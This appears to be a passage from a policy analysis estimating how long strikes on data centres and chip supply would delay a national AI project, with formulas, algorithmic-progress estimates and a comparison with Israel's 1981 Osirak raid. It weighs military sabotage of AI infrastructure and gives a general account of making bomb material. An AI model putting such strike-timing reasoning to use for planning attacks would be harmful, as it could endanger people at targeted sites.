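A strike on data centres would interrupt AI research for far less than two generations. The invented project regained its former computing power in nine months, and its engineers had 20,000 chips to practise on in the meantime, so few of them would forget much. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge and the unravelling of materials and institutions as parts of dismantling a weapons programme. Bombing a data centre destroys materials but leaves the institution in place.

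The project could still lose skills if people died or left. An attacker might target researchers, as Israel did with nuclear scientists in Iran. But the leading AI companies have thousands of researchers, even if only hundreds are critical. Replacements would probably need less training than weapons designers did, since large language models are so new that hardly anyone has ten years' experience training them.

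AI researchers also change employers often and take their skills with them. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. A struck project could therefore hire people who had done similar work elsewhere. However, a Chinese project could not easily hire from American companies, and a secret state project might find recruiting even harder.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) mentions other ways methods spread, including publications, rumours, and studying a rival's model to work out how its developer built it. A company can also train its own model on a rival's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic says that the Chinese company MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude for this purpose. Sometimes it is enough to learn that something is possible. MacKenzie and Spinardi make this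 point about the atomic bomb. Before Hiroshima, several governments doubted that building one was worth the effort.

AI developers copy one another far faster than states copied the bomb. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a single consumer chip trail the frontier by a year or less. This is only indirect evidence about skill, because a company that distils a rival's model can reach the same capability without learning how the rival got there. A project that leads the field has nobody to copy, so it depends more on its own people.

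A struck project might have trouble keeping up its researchers' skill at judging which methods will work at large scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many new methods "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Researchers learn to tell the difference by trying methods in large runs, much as weapons designers learned from nuclear tests. A project with no large cluster can't do this. Over nine months its researchers would probably keep the judgement they had, but they would not gain experience with the next size of model.

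### What a year of better methods is worth

Even if a project's chips stood idle, algorithmic efficiency would keep rising through the work of researchers elsewhere. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a run that needs *C₀* today will need

*C(t)* = *C₀* / *gᵗ*

after *t* years. With *g* = 3, a run that needs 300,000 chip-months today needs 100,000 a year from now and about 33,000 the year after.

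If a strike interrupts a training run, a checkpoint made with the old methods may not suit the new ones. Suppose the run was half finished when the strike hit, with 150,000 chip-months remaining. If the project could not get chips for a year, it would do better to discard the checkpoint and start again with the new methods, which would take only 100,000 chip-months. At this rate of improvement, starting again takes less computing than resuming once the delay exceeds about seven and a half months. Some improvements, such as better data, can also help a run that resumes from an old checkpoint, but a new model design usually requires a fresh start.

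New methods don't automatically cancel the delay, because the project would have had them without the strike too. The project also has to learn of them, which is harder if a competitor keeps the best ones secret.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Published values of *g* range from about 3 to 60. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the lowest main estimate, with the computing power needed halving about every eight months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) gives a main estimate of 6. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025) gives 16 or 60, depending on how he averages his results. The table's last two columns follow from the yearly factor.

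| Source | Yearly factor | Range given | Time to halve | Share needed after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 1.5–64 | 8 months | 33% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 2–50 | 5 months | 17% |
| Epoch AI's newsletter (a best guess) | 10 | 2–50 | 4 months | 10% |
| MIRI, median | 16 | see below | 3 months | 6% |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | see below | 2 months | 2% |

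Scher expects a factor of about 20 over the following year, with an 80% chance that the true value lies between 2 and 200. He did not simply take this estimate from either of his results.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The estimate of 3 is based on models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the long initial phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Scher uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, the later phase that teaches a model to reason and follow instructions. Post-training has improved a lot in recent years, so Scher's higher figure is not surprising.

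The methods differ as well. For each of several levels of capability, Scher finds the models that reached it with less computing power than any before them and fits a line through them. The median slope implies that efficiency rises 16-fold a year, while an average using his own weights for each level implies 60-fold. These lines often rest on a handful of models, so one unusual pair can badly distort them. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the computing power for training. At that rate, efficiency would rise more than 200-million-fold in a year.

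The two papers by Ho and colleagues rely mainly on statistical models of how capability depends on computing power and time. These models make better use of scarce data but can give wrong results if their assumptions are wrong. The writer of Epoch AI's newsletter, who worked on some of the estimates, concedes that one of them treats all companies as having equally good software at any given date. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argues that correcting this could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower.

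Developers also tune newer models more heavily to the tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought Scher's estimate was too high for reasons like these. Two rough checks do support the low end, though. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, cites a guess of about 4 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about 3 based on the falling prices of open models.

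For a struck project, the right figure depends on whether anyone has already reached its goal. Scher measures catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the computing needed to match an existing model falls. That includes gains from distillation, which trains a model to imitate a better one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the computing. If the project is seeking a capability that no model has yet, there is no better model to distill, and a factor of 16 or 60 is much too optimistic. A factor nearer 3 seems safer, and an analyst should also try 2.

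Even 3 may be too high for a project that has stopped growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. At 10²³ operations, the trend implies a gain of over 20,000 times. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 may have come from two innovations whose benefits increase with scale. If so, much of what looks like a steady supply of new ideas is the effect of larger training runs, and a project limited to its old computing power, or less, would gain more slowly. However, their experiments stop at 10¹⁸ operations, so the figure for 10²³ is extrapolated across five powers of ten. Better data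 may also explain much of the progress, and it is less clear how far its benefits depend on scale.

### Finding new methods takes chips

Researchers who have lost their chips can still read about other people's methods, but they need computing power to find their own. They test an idea by training small models with and without it, then try it at larger scales if it looks promising.

In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu estimate that 9.6% of this went to the final training runs of its released models. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that published their spending when they went public. At all three companies, the rest went to experiments, making artificial training data, and models that were never released.

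These percentages are rough because Epoch AI took OpenAI's total from press reports of investor documents, which included a forecast for the last months of the year, and had to guess how the company spread its research costs over time. The figures also measure spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so their share of the computation is probably smaller than their share of the spending.

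If they are roughly right, though, they can be used to estimate how much computing know-how saves. Suppose a project has used 100,000 chip-months on a model, including 10,000 on the final run, and the strike destroys every checkpoint. If the logs survive, or the staff remember which experiments worked, the project can repeat the final run with 10,000 chip-months. If it has lost that knowledge too, it might need up to 100,000. The true figure would be lower, because some of the experiments were for later models and some methods have since become public.

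The same split affects how a project would use its surviving chips. If the invented project divided its computing as OpenAI did, its final runs would take the equivalent of 10,000 chips for a year, and its other research would take 90,000. The 20,000 surviving chips could do all the final runs, but that would leave only 10,000 for other research, a cut of almost 90%. The current model might still be late, because its final run would have fewer chips. GPT-4.5 probably used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months, and the same run on 20,000 would take two to five times as long. The cut in other research would set back the next model more.

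Researchers disagree about how much a chip shortage slows the discovery of new methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computing power was needed to develop 36 pre-training innovations used in two well-documented models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers could have found half of them with only eight H100s, or with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. Barnett concludes that limits on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

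This suggests that a project with 20,000 chips left could still do a lot of useful research. But half of the innovations may provide less than half of the gain. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a few innovations provide most of the gain, and the most valuable may be those that researchers can only recognise in large runs. Barnett also finds that among the innovations that took significant resources, the amount needed has doubled each year. Epoch AI's newsletter lists the effect of a computing shortage on research as an open question, and nobody seems to have observed a leading laboratory before and after it lost most of its chips.

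### When the researchers run on chips too

By 2026, a strike that spared the staff would no longer have left the project with all its labour, because AI was also doing some of the work. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing over 80% of the code added to the company's own software, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder covered the same announcement under the headline *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

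Anthropic also reported a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, as summarised by gentic.news. The median respondent estimated that they got about four times as much done with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's best model. In another Anthropic test, the model chose a better next step in a research session than the human had in 64% of cases, up from 51% for an earlier model in November 2025. All these figures come from the company, which sells the model, and people often misjudge how much a tool speeds up their work. Writing a large share of the code also doesn't mean doing a large share of the research, because people still mostly chose the problems and recognised the dead ends.

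Suppose the fourfold figure is still right. A project has 1,000 researchers, and AI agents running on 10,000 of its 100,000 chips do the work of another 3,000. The *Compute Forecast* predicts that a leading company will use 5–10% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% for experiments. If bombs destroy 80,000 chips and the project cuts every use in proportion, the remaining agents do the work of 600 people. Total labour falls from 4,000 to 1,600, even though no researcher has been hurt. The project could keep all its agents running, but they would then take up half of the surviving chips.

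In practice the loss might be smaller. Anthropic said that Claude produced code faster than people could review it, so some of the agents' output was already waiting for review. The project could also run agents on small, scattered groups of rented chips. It could pay for a competitor's model, if the competitor and its government allowed this, or use an open one. Neither would work as well with the project's own code and past experiments as a model trained on them.

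MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument that know-how fades without practice may apply here after all. Engineers who have let agents write nearly all their code for two years have had little practice, and might work more slowly without the agents than they did before using them. No published study seems to have measured this at an AI company.

Anthropic has also described a future in which AI systems design their own successors and the available computing power determines how fast they progress. A project at that stage would lose research labour almost in proportion to the chips it lost. Even if all its staff survived, they would help it much less than they would today.

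## Calculating the delay from lost computing power

An analyst can make a first estimate of the delay from three numbers: the share of the chips that the strike destroyed, how fast the stock of chips was growing, and how much the strike reduced the supply of new ones. A fuller calculation also has to account for the research that the chips were being used for.

### Regaining the old stock

Suppose a country's stock of AI chips grows by a factor *G* a year. A strike destroys a share *f* of the stock, and from then on the country adds new chips at a share *p* of the planned rate. If the stock just before the strike counts as 1, the planned additions over the next *t* years are *Gᵗ* − 1, so the country has

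*S(t)* = (1 − *f*) + *p*(*Gᵗ* − 1).

It regains its old stock when *S(t)* reaches 1, which takes

*t* = ln(1 + *f*/*p*) / ln *G* years.

With threefold annual growth planned and nine-tenths of the chips destroyed, the country regains its pre-strike number of chips in about seven months if additions continue as planned (*p* = 1), or in about 2.1 years if they fall to a tenth of the plan (*p* = 0.1). The first figure is short because the country had planned to install twice as many chips in the next year as it owned before the strike.

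Without the strike, the country would have had more than its old stock by then. Its lag is the time between the date when it would have had a given stock and the date when it actually has it. If additions continue as planned, the lag after *t* years is

*L(t)* = −ln(1 − *f*/*Gᵗ*) / ln *G*.

On the day after the strike, the country has as many chips as it had 25 months earlier. After one year it has 2.1 times its old stock instead of 3 times, which puts it about four months behind. After two years it has 8.1 times instead of 9 times, and is about one month behind. The lag shrinks because the number of missing chips stays the same while the total stock grows.

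These inputs are only illustrative. The world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to a summary of Epoch AI's data. The 2025 *Compute Forecast* projected growth of 2.25-fold a year from March 2025 to December 2027, reaching 100 million H100e. The table shows the same calculation for both rates, again with nine-tenths of the chips destroyed.

| Result, in months | *G* = 3 | *G* = 3.3 | *G* = 2.25 |
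|---|---|---|---|
| Time to regain the old stock, additions as planned | 7.0 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| Time to regain the old stock, additions at a tenth | 25 | 23 | 34 |
| Lag after one year, additions as planned | 3.9 | 3.2 | 7.6 |
| Lag after two years, additions as planned | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.9 |

The measured rate may be too high for the next few years, because the computing power sold each quarter has been growing only about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the growth of the stock will eventually slow to the same rate.

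Losing nine-tenths of a country's chips is also an extreme case. The five largest American sites hold about 18% of the national total. If the United States lost all five and its other building plans were unaffected, it would replace those chips in less than two months at 3.3-fold annual growth.

Over several years, *p* affects the delay much more than *f* does. If additions stay below plan permanently, the lag settles at ln(1/*p*) / ln *G* years, whether the strike destroyed a fifth of the country's chips or nine-tenths. At threefold annual growth, a country ends up 7.6 months behind if it adds chips at half the planned rate, and 25 months behind if it adds them at a tenth of that rate.

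The delay to a milestone differs from the lag in chips because research and training depend on computing work accumulated over time. Suppose a task would take a country one year using all its chips, and its stock of chips triples each year. If a strike destroys nine-tenths of the chips and additions continue as planned, the country finishes the task four months late. A two-year task would be 2.4 months late, twice the lag in chips at that point, because the country still has to make up the work it missed in the first months. If additions also fall to a tenth of the planned amount, the one-year task is 21 months late and the two-year task is 24 months late.

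### A model of strikes on national computing power

The LessWrong essay whose author judged permanent denial impossible is based on a much fuller version of this calculation. Delaney mentored the project. The author also published a longer paper, with the method in an appendix. The code is public too, and readers can change the assumptions in an interactive version.

The author's targets for AI progress are levels of effective compute that correspond to milestones from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These milestones include superintelligence and an AI that does AI research better than the best humans.

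Next, the author projects how much computing power the United States and China will have. The growth of the world total comes from the *Compute Forecast*, and each country's share and how it is spread among sites come mainly from Epoch AI's data. For China, the author starts from other estimates, which put its share at about 14%. The model lowers this to 9% by the date of the strike, on the assumption that the United States will have partly cut off China's chip imports, chip smuggling and use of chips abroad.

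The third part of the calculation is the AI Futures Project's model of software progress, in which more computing power speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. A strike therefore slows algorithmic progress as well as training.

The strike scenarios differ in what percentage of computing power they destroy, whether the attacker also hits the chip supply, whether the attacks continue, and whether the government gives the surviving chips to one developer.

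The estimated delays depend on a forecast that has changed a lot. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), an update from the AI Futures Project, puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did. That revision is about as large as the delays the strike model produces. Much of any error in the forecast may cancel out, since both dates in the comparison come from it, but the error would still affect the estimate of how close the project was to its goal at the time of the strikes.

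### What each kind of strike achieves

The author estimates an overall delay of roughly one to five years. In every scenario, an attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by at most three years.

Strikes on large data centres alone cause the least delay. The author finds that losing 50–90% of present computing power would have very little effect on the date of superintelligence, because more computing power is added each year than the year before.

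Stopping most chip production can delay superintelligence nearly ten times as long as destroying data centres, but it only works well if done years in advance. By the time AI systems are powerful enough to alarm a rival, the country building them may already have installed most of the chips it needs. If China stopped production, it would also cut off its own supply, because it relies on legal and smuggled imports of Nvidia chips.

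Attacking data centres and chip supply together doesn't raise the longest possible delay by much, but it keeps the delay long until later in the project. In the most effective scenario, the attacker also destroys 90% of new computing power each month after an initial loss of 90%, while the damaged factories produce few chips.

The simple formula shows why timing matters so much. The next table applies it, treating the milestone as reaching a certain stock of chips and assuming threefold growth. "Data centres" means a single loss of 90% of installed chips, and "chip supply" means a permanent 90% cut in new ones. The figures in the table are not the author's results.

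| Delay in months, by time left to the milestone | 1 month left | 1 year left | 3 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres only | 6.5 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Chip supply only | 6.3 | 21 | 25 |
| Both | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Both, with continued destruction of 90% of new chips | 49 | 50 | 50 |

When the project has three years left, nearly all the chips the country will use have not yet been made. Destroying its existing chips delays the project by eleven days, while cutting the supply of new ones delays it by two years. With one month left, the country already has most of the chips it needs, and the two strikes cause about the same delay. Only a strike on both the existing chips and the supply causes a long delay at every stage.

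The last row also shows why continued destruction is so effective. Cutting a country's computing power from 100% to 10% delays its AI project by 25 months, and a further cut to 1% adds another 25 months, although it destroys far fewer chips. However, an attacker would have to keep bombing for years to get this result, and the formula assumes that the attacks succeed every month.

The table gives the same delay for a combined strike whether it comes early or late, but in the author's model early strikes cause longer delays. In a comment on a related LessWrong post, the author gave results for a case in which the leading developer loses 90% of its present and future computing power and the attacker also hits the chip supply. An early strike in either country delayed superintelligence by about 7.5 years, while a strike just before the developer would have finished training delayed it by six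 months. The 7.5-year delay is above the overall range of one to five years, and the six-month delay would only just meet Delaney's threshold for successful sabotage.

The main reason for this difference is software. In the author's model, AI systems do more of the research as they improve, so effective compute grows fastest near the end. If it is growing a hundredfold a year when the strike comes, a project that loses nine-tenths of its effective compute is set back by ln 10 / ln 100, or half a year. At ninefold growth, it would be set back by about a year.

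### Giving the surviving chips to one developer

After a strike, a government could take chips from other users and give them to its leading developer. The author assumes that the developer would get 90% of the country's surviving computing power and 90% of all later additions. The developer would also stop serving customers, who would otherwise have used 37% of its computing power at first and a smaller share later. If the government does this in the same month as the combined strike, the delay almost disappears.

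Rough figures for the end of 2025 suggest that a leading AI developer could have more computing power for research after a strike that destroyed 90% of the country's chips than it had before. The United States then had about 14.4 million H100e, counting all chips sold, so 1.44 million would remain. OpenAI, the largest user among the five leading developers, had about 1.74 million H100e and used half of that, or 0.87 million, for research and development. If it received nine-tenths of the remaining computing power for research, it would have 1.3 million H100e, about 1.5 times as much as before the strike.

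The calculation overstates the computing power OpenAI would get, because many of the chips sold were not yet running. If only 12 million H100e were in operation worldwide, OpenAI would get about 780,000, or a tenth less than it had been using for research. Either way, pooling makes up for most or all of the immediate loss, because even the largest developer used only about an eighth of the national stock.

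If the attacker hits only the chip supply, pooling can leave the developer better off than before. With every installed chip intact, nine-tenths of the American stock would be about 13 million H100e, fifteen times what OpenAI used for research. An undisturbed developer whose computing power grew 3.3-fold a year would need about 2.3 years to reach that level. The author gives the example of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that frightens the US government into pooling the country's chips, which gives the leading American developer more computing power than it would otherwise have had.

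Pooling chips reduces the delay only if the government would not have done it without a strike. If it had already planned to give one developer most of the country's chips, the project would also have finished earlier without a strike, so pooling would not make up for the loss. The government also could not pool chips a second time, because after a second strike it would have few left to take from anyone else.

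The author's figure of 90% is also high. Some users could not easily give up their chips, and scattered chips are less useful for training, so the delay would be longer. But even if a government gave the developer only half of the surviving chips, they would replace a large part of the developer's loss.

### How far software progress depends on chips

Fast software progress shortens the delay in these calculations, but only if it continues after the strike. If chips and algorithms each improve threefold a year, effective compute grows ninefold a year. A project that loses nine-tenths of its chips is then set back 12.6 months at first, half the delay calculated from chip growth alone. If the shortage of chips then slows its work on algorithms, the project falls further behind.

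*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes the strictest assumption about this dependence. It studies time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, this length doubled about every seven months.

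Whitfill and colleagues assume that the time horizon depends on training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*. Efficiency improves according to

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) *E*^*λ*,

where *E* is the computing power used for experiments, *β* is how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and *λ* is how much extra experiments help. Human and AI researchers don't appear in the equation, because the authors assume that experiments are the bottleneck. In the long run, *A* then grows at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of *E*. If computing power has grown at a steady rate and the time horizon has too, the two growth rates must be proportional. Halving the growth of computing power would halve the growth of the time horizon.

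Whitfill and colleagues apply this to a slowdown that OpenAI expected in its own spending on computing power. They project that AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. These delays come from slower growth alone, without any attack, so a fall in new chips that lasts for years could matter more than a large loss that the country soon replaces.

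The same equations also apply to a strike. Suppose a project loses nine-tenths of its chips and stays at a tenth of its planned computing power. It keeps the algorithms it has already discovered, so at first its effective compute is less than 25 months behind. But it then discovers new ones more slowly, and the lag grows towards the full 25 months, so software progress doesn't shorten the delay in the long run.

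The evidence for this model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because the models within each family use nearly the same algorithms. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model had been trained. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this decisive, partly because gains seemed to level off in the largest models. When they add human researchers to the equation, progress depends less on chips as long as the number of researchers keeps growing.

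The model also excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without more chips. If that were possible, a project with a few surviving chips might still accelerate, and the delay would be much shorter than the model implies.

Another LessWrong analysis, which uses a modified version of the AI Futures Project's model, falls between these extremes. It estimates that a project cut to a tenth of its computing power would progress about six times more slowly than if its computing power had stayed constant, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. The cut applies equally to the computing power used for experiments, training and running AI researchers.

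A project that loses nine-tenths of its chips keeps its best model and can still train and use it, so it doesn't lose nine-tenths of its past progress. But newly discovered algorithms don't improve the training it has already done. The project has to use computing power to turn them into a better model, and it has only a tenth as much as before. It therefore progresses a tenth as fast at first, then partly recovers its speed as its software improves.

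If research effort falls by a factor *r*, the lasting slowdown is

*N* = (*r* × 10^*β*)^(1/(1+*β*)),

where *β* again measures how fast new improvements become harder to find. For example, with *r* = 4 and *β* = 1, progress slows 6.3-fold. If improvements hardly become harder to find, the slowdown is close to *r*. If they become harder very quickly, it approaches ten. The true slowdown may be larger than the analysis suggests, because it assumes that the project never has to start a training run from scratch.

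A sixfold slowdown causes a long delay only if the shortage of computing power lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models deliberate restraint by AI developers, uses an AI Futures Project figure of 18 months for the last stage of development at full speed. This stage runs from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At one-sixth speed, it would take nine years. But a project that regained its old computing power after seven months would lose less than six months compared with one that had kept the same computing power throughout.

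*Agreements Have a Clock* also assumes that the stock of installed chips keeps growing whatever a developer does. A developer that pauses therefore reaches each later level of capability with more computing power than it would have had without the pause. A project hit by strikes would benefit in the same way if others kept building data centres and it could use them.

Some progress needs few chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a test that combined three well-known improvements to language models: a way of keeping the numbers inside the network stable, a way of encoding the order of words, and a more efficient way of using a chip's memory. Together they gave the same result as about 3.5 times more computing power, even in a small model. A project could have found such improvements on a small cluster. But Epoch AI describes the gain as far smaller than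 the gains from other advances.

The gap between the United States and China gives a rough check on these estimates. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a roughly tenfold American advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. The simple formula gives a similar delay, 12.6 to 25 months, for a project left with a tenth of its planned computing power. But Chinese developers can narrow the gap by copying American methods. A project that was leading the field when it was struck would have less to copy, so its delay could be longer.

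### Whether rebuilding continues as planned

The strike model assumes that the country keeps to its original building schedule whatever happens. Private investors might not want to pay for data centres that an enemy could bomb, and insurers might not want to cover them. The model's author expects this too, but thinks a government might pay instead if it considered the data centres important enough.

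If neither paid in full, the delay would be longer than in the model. With threefold annual growth, a country that lost nine-tenths of its chips and then added new ones at half the planned rate would take 11.2 months to regain its old stock instead of seven. Its lag behind the original plan would eventually settle at 7.6 months instead of shrinking to almost nothing. A government could also spend more than planned. If it added chips at one and a half times the planned rate, it would exceed the stock it had originally planned after about eleven months, if factories could make the extra chips.

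Investment might slow down even without a strike. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors prefer to expand in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to see the results of each stage before paying for the next. Larger projects take longer to go from planning to completion, so investors wait longer for results and computing power grows more slowly. After a strike, investors would also want to know whether the last stage had survived.

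Destroyed chips take longer to replace when the stock grows more slowly. If the stock only doubled each year, the country would need eleven months to regain its old level after a 90% loss, even if it kept adding chips as planned. A year after the strike, it would be ten months behind schedule, compared with four months if the stock tripled each year. With slower growth, the project would also reach its milestone later even without a strike, so an attacker would have more time to decide whether to strike.

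The formula also assumes that computing power is added steadily, but additions come in large buildings that take months or years to complete. If the country had planned to install most of the next year's chips at the bombed site, additions might fall well below plan until it found other buildings. If the new chips were going to unfinished sites elsewhere, *p* might stay close to 1.

### Shares of computing power and real sites

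Both the formula and the strike model start from a given percentage of national computing power destroyed. The resulting estimates therefore cover the delay that loss would cause, not whether an attacker could cause the loss. An attack on a country with many data centres would probably destroy much less than 90% of its chips, so the national delay would be shorter than the model's estimate.

An estimate based on national losses can be too low for a single project. A developer with most of its chips at one site might lose 80% of them in a strike, while the country as a whole lost only 5%. Unless the government or other companies lent it chips, its delay would be far longer than the national estimate. An estimate for one project should therefore use that project's own losses and planned additions, and count borrowed chips separately.

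Counting chips by their rated speed also doesn't show how much work they do. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that such counts measure a theoretical maximum, which is far above actual performance. A strike might widen this gap if the surviving chips were far apart or of different types, and that would lengthen the delay. Engineers who were short of chips might also narrow the gap by improving the software, which would shorten the delay. A national share of computing power doesn't reflect either change.

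*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that the United States has 14.3 million AI chips and China has 4.6 million, but argues that these totals matter less than whether a country can gather enough chips for one developer. It estimates that China has enough to match the largest American training runs, which use about 100,000 chips. If a strike destroyed 90% of China's chips, the remaining 460,000 would be enough for four such runs, provided China could bring them together and power them.

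## Testing the estimate against Iraq and Syria

The longest records for testing these estimates of delay come from nuclear programmes. Israel destroyed unfinished reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and researchers have since learned a good deal about what each country did next.

In both cases, an analyst who considered only the building could have forecast a delay of about six years. France agreed to supply the Iraqi reactor in 1975, and American officials believed that work on the Syrian one began in 2001, so each project was about six years old when its reactor was bombed. A state that restarted at once and worked at the same pace would have needed another six years to get back to the same point. But Iraq switched to a different method and was getting close to a bomb a decade later, while Syria is not known to have rebuilt anything.

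### Two ways to make the material for a bomb

A nuclear weapon needs several kilograms of plutonium or roughly 20 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but a reactor makes it when uranium-238, the most common form of uranium, absorbs neutrons. Workers then remove the uranium from the reactor and separate out the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing. Because the used uranium is dangerously radioactive, they handle it by remote control in shielded rooms called hot cells or, for large amounts, in a whole plant.

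Enrichment doesn't require a reactor. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a nuclear explosion, and weapons typically use uranium enriched to around 90%. Gas centrifuges raise the share of uranium-235 by spinning uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards. Electromagnetic separation sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the paths of the lighter atoms more sharply.

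A reactor is one large building that gives off a lot of heat, so it is hard to hide and a single raid can destroy it. A state can spread enrichment equipment among several ordinary-looking buildings. Whether it makes plutonium or enriched uranium, it still has to design a weapon, with explosives that squeeze the core evenly and a device that starts the chain reaction at the right instant.

### What Israel destroyed at Osirak

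Iraq first asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005). France instead agreed to supply a 70-megawatt research reactor, later known as Osirak, and a second, much smaller reactor. In September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, publicly called the purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon.

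Fields's *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* describes two earlier attacks that failed to stop the project. In 1979 Israeli agents damaged the reactor cores while they were still in France, and in September 1980 Iranian jets bombed the site near Baghdad but hit only secondary buildings. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the larger reactor in under two minutes, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The reactor had never operated. The raid did not destroy the roughly 12 kilograms of highly enriched fuel that had arrived from France the year before. The fuel stayed in Iraq under the supervision of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects civilian nuclear sites.

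Estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have made vary greatly. The table lists the ones Reiter collected, including one by Jeremy Tamsett, who wrote what Reiter considers the best defence of the raid. The last column shows how long the reactor would have taken to make 5 kilograms, which is enough for a very advanced bomb design, though Iraq's first bomb would probably have needed more.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time for 5 kg |
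|---|---|---|
| Tamsett | 25 kg | 2.4 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq, in 1979 | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| An IAEA official (one bomb every four years) | about 1.25 kg | 4 years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| US Congressional Research Service (10–30 years for one warhead) | about 0.2–0.5 kg | 10–30 years |

Much depends on how drastically Iraq would have been willing to rearrange the reactor. The CIA thought that surrounding the core with a blanket of uranium could raise output to 10 kilograms a year, but it strongly doubted that Iraq could do this unnoticed.

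Even a small diversion would have been difficult to hide. French technicians worked at the reactor all the time and filed daily reports, and their contract ran until 1989. IAEA inspectors were to visit every two to four weeks, and cameras were to monitor the reactor pool. Making enough plutonium for one weapon would have required moving heavy radioactive rods in or out of the pool about 1,200 times. The reactor would also have used more fuel than its research required, and France could have stopped supplying it. France planned to switch to a fuel with only 7% uranium-235, which was less suitable for making plutonium and useless as bomb material.

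Some critics doubted these safeguards. Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, argued that Iraq could find excuses to keep inspectors away, as it had for several months after the Iranian raid. A wartime blackout, like the one in January 1981, could have made the cameras useless. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed on site in 1980, and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. Iraq could have expelled the inspectors and technicians and run the reactor alone, but Imad Khadduri, who worked in the Iraqi programme, thought this would have failed because the supply of fuel was limited.

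Iraq would also have had to extract the plutonium. Betts points out in *The Osirak fallacy* (2006) that Iraq had made no move towards building the reprocessing plant it would have needed to extract significant amounts. It had hot cells from Italy that could have handled small amounts, but foreign technicians regularly worked near those too.

### What Iraq did after the raid

In September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned in 1979. He told Jafar that Iraq needed something to deter Israel and that the goal was now to build a weapon in secret. By Reiter's figures, the nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. It is unclear which years those sums cover, and the journalist Bob Woodward, quoted in +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi*, puts the number of people at 5,000. The ratios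 are therefore rough, but on either account the programme grew more than tenfold.

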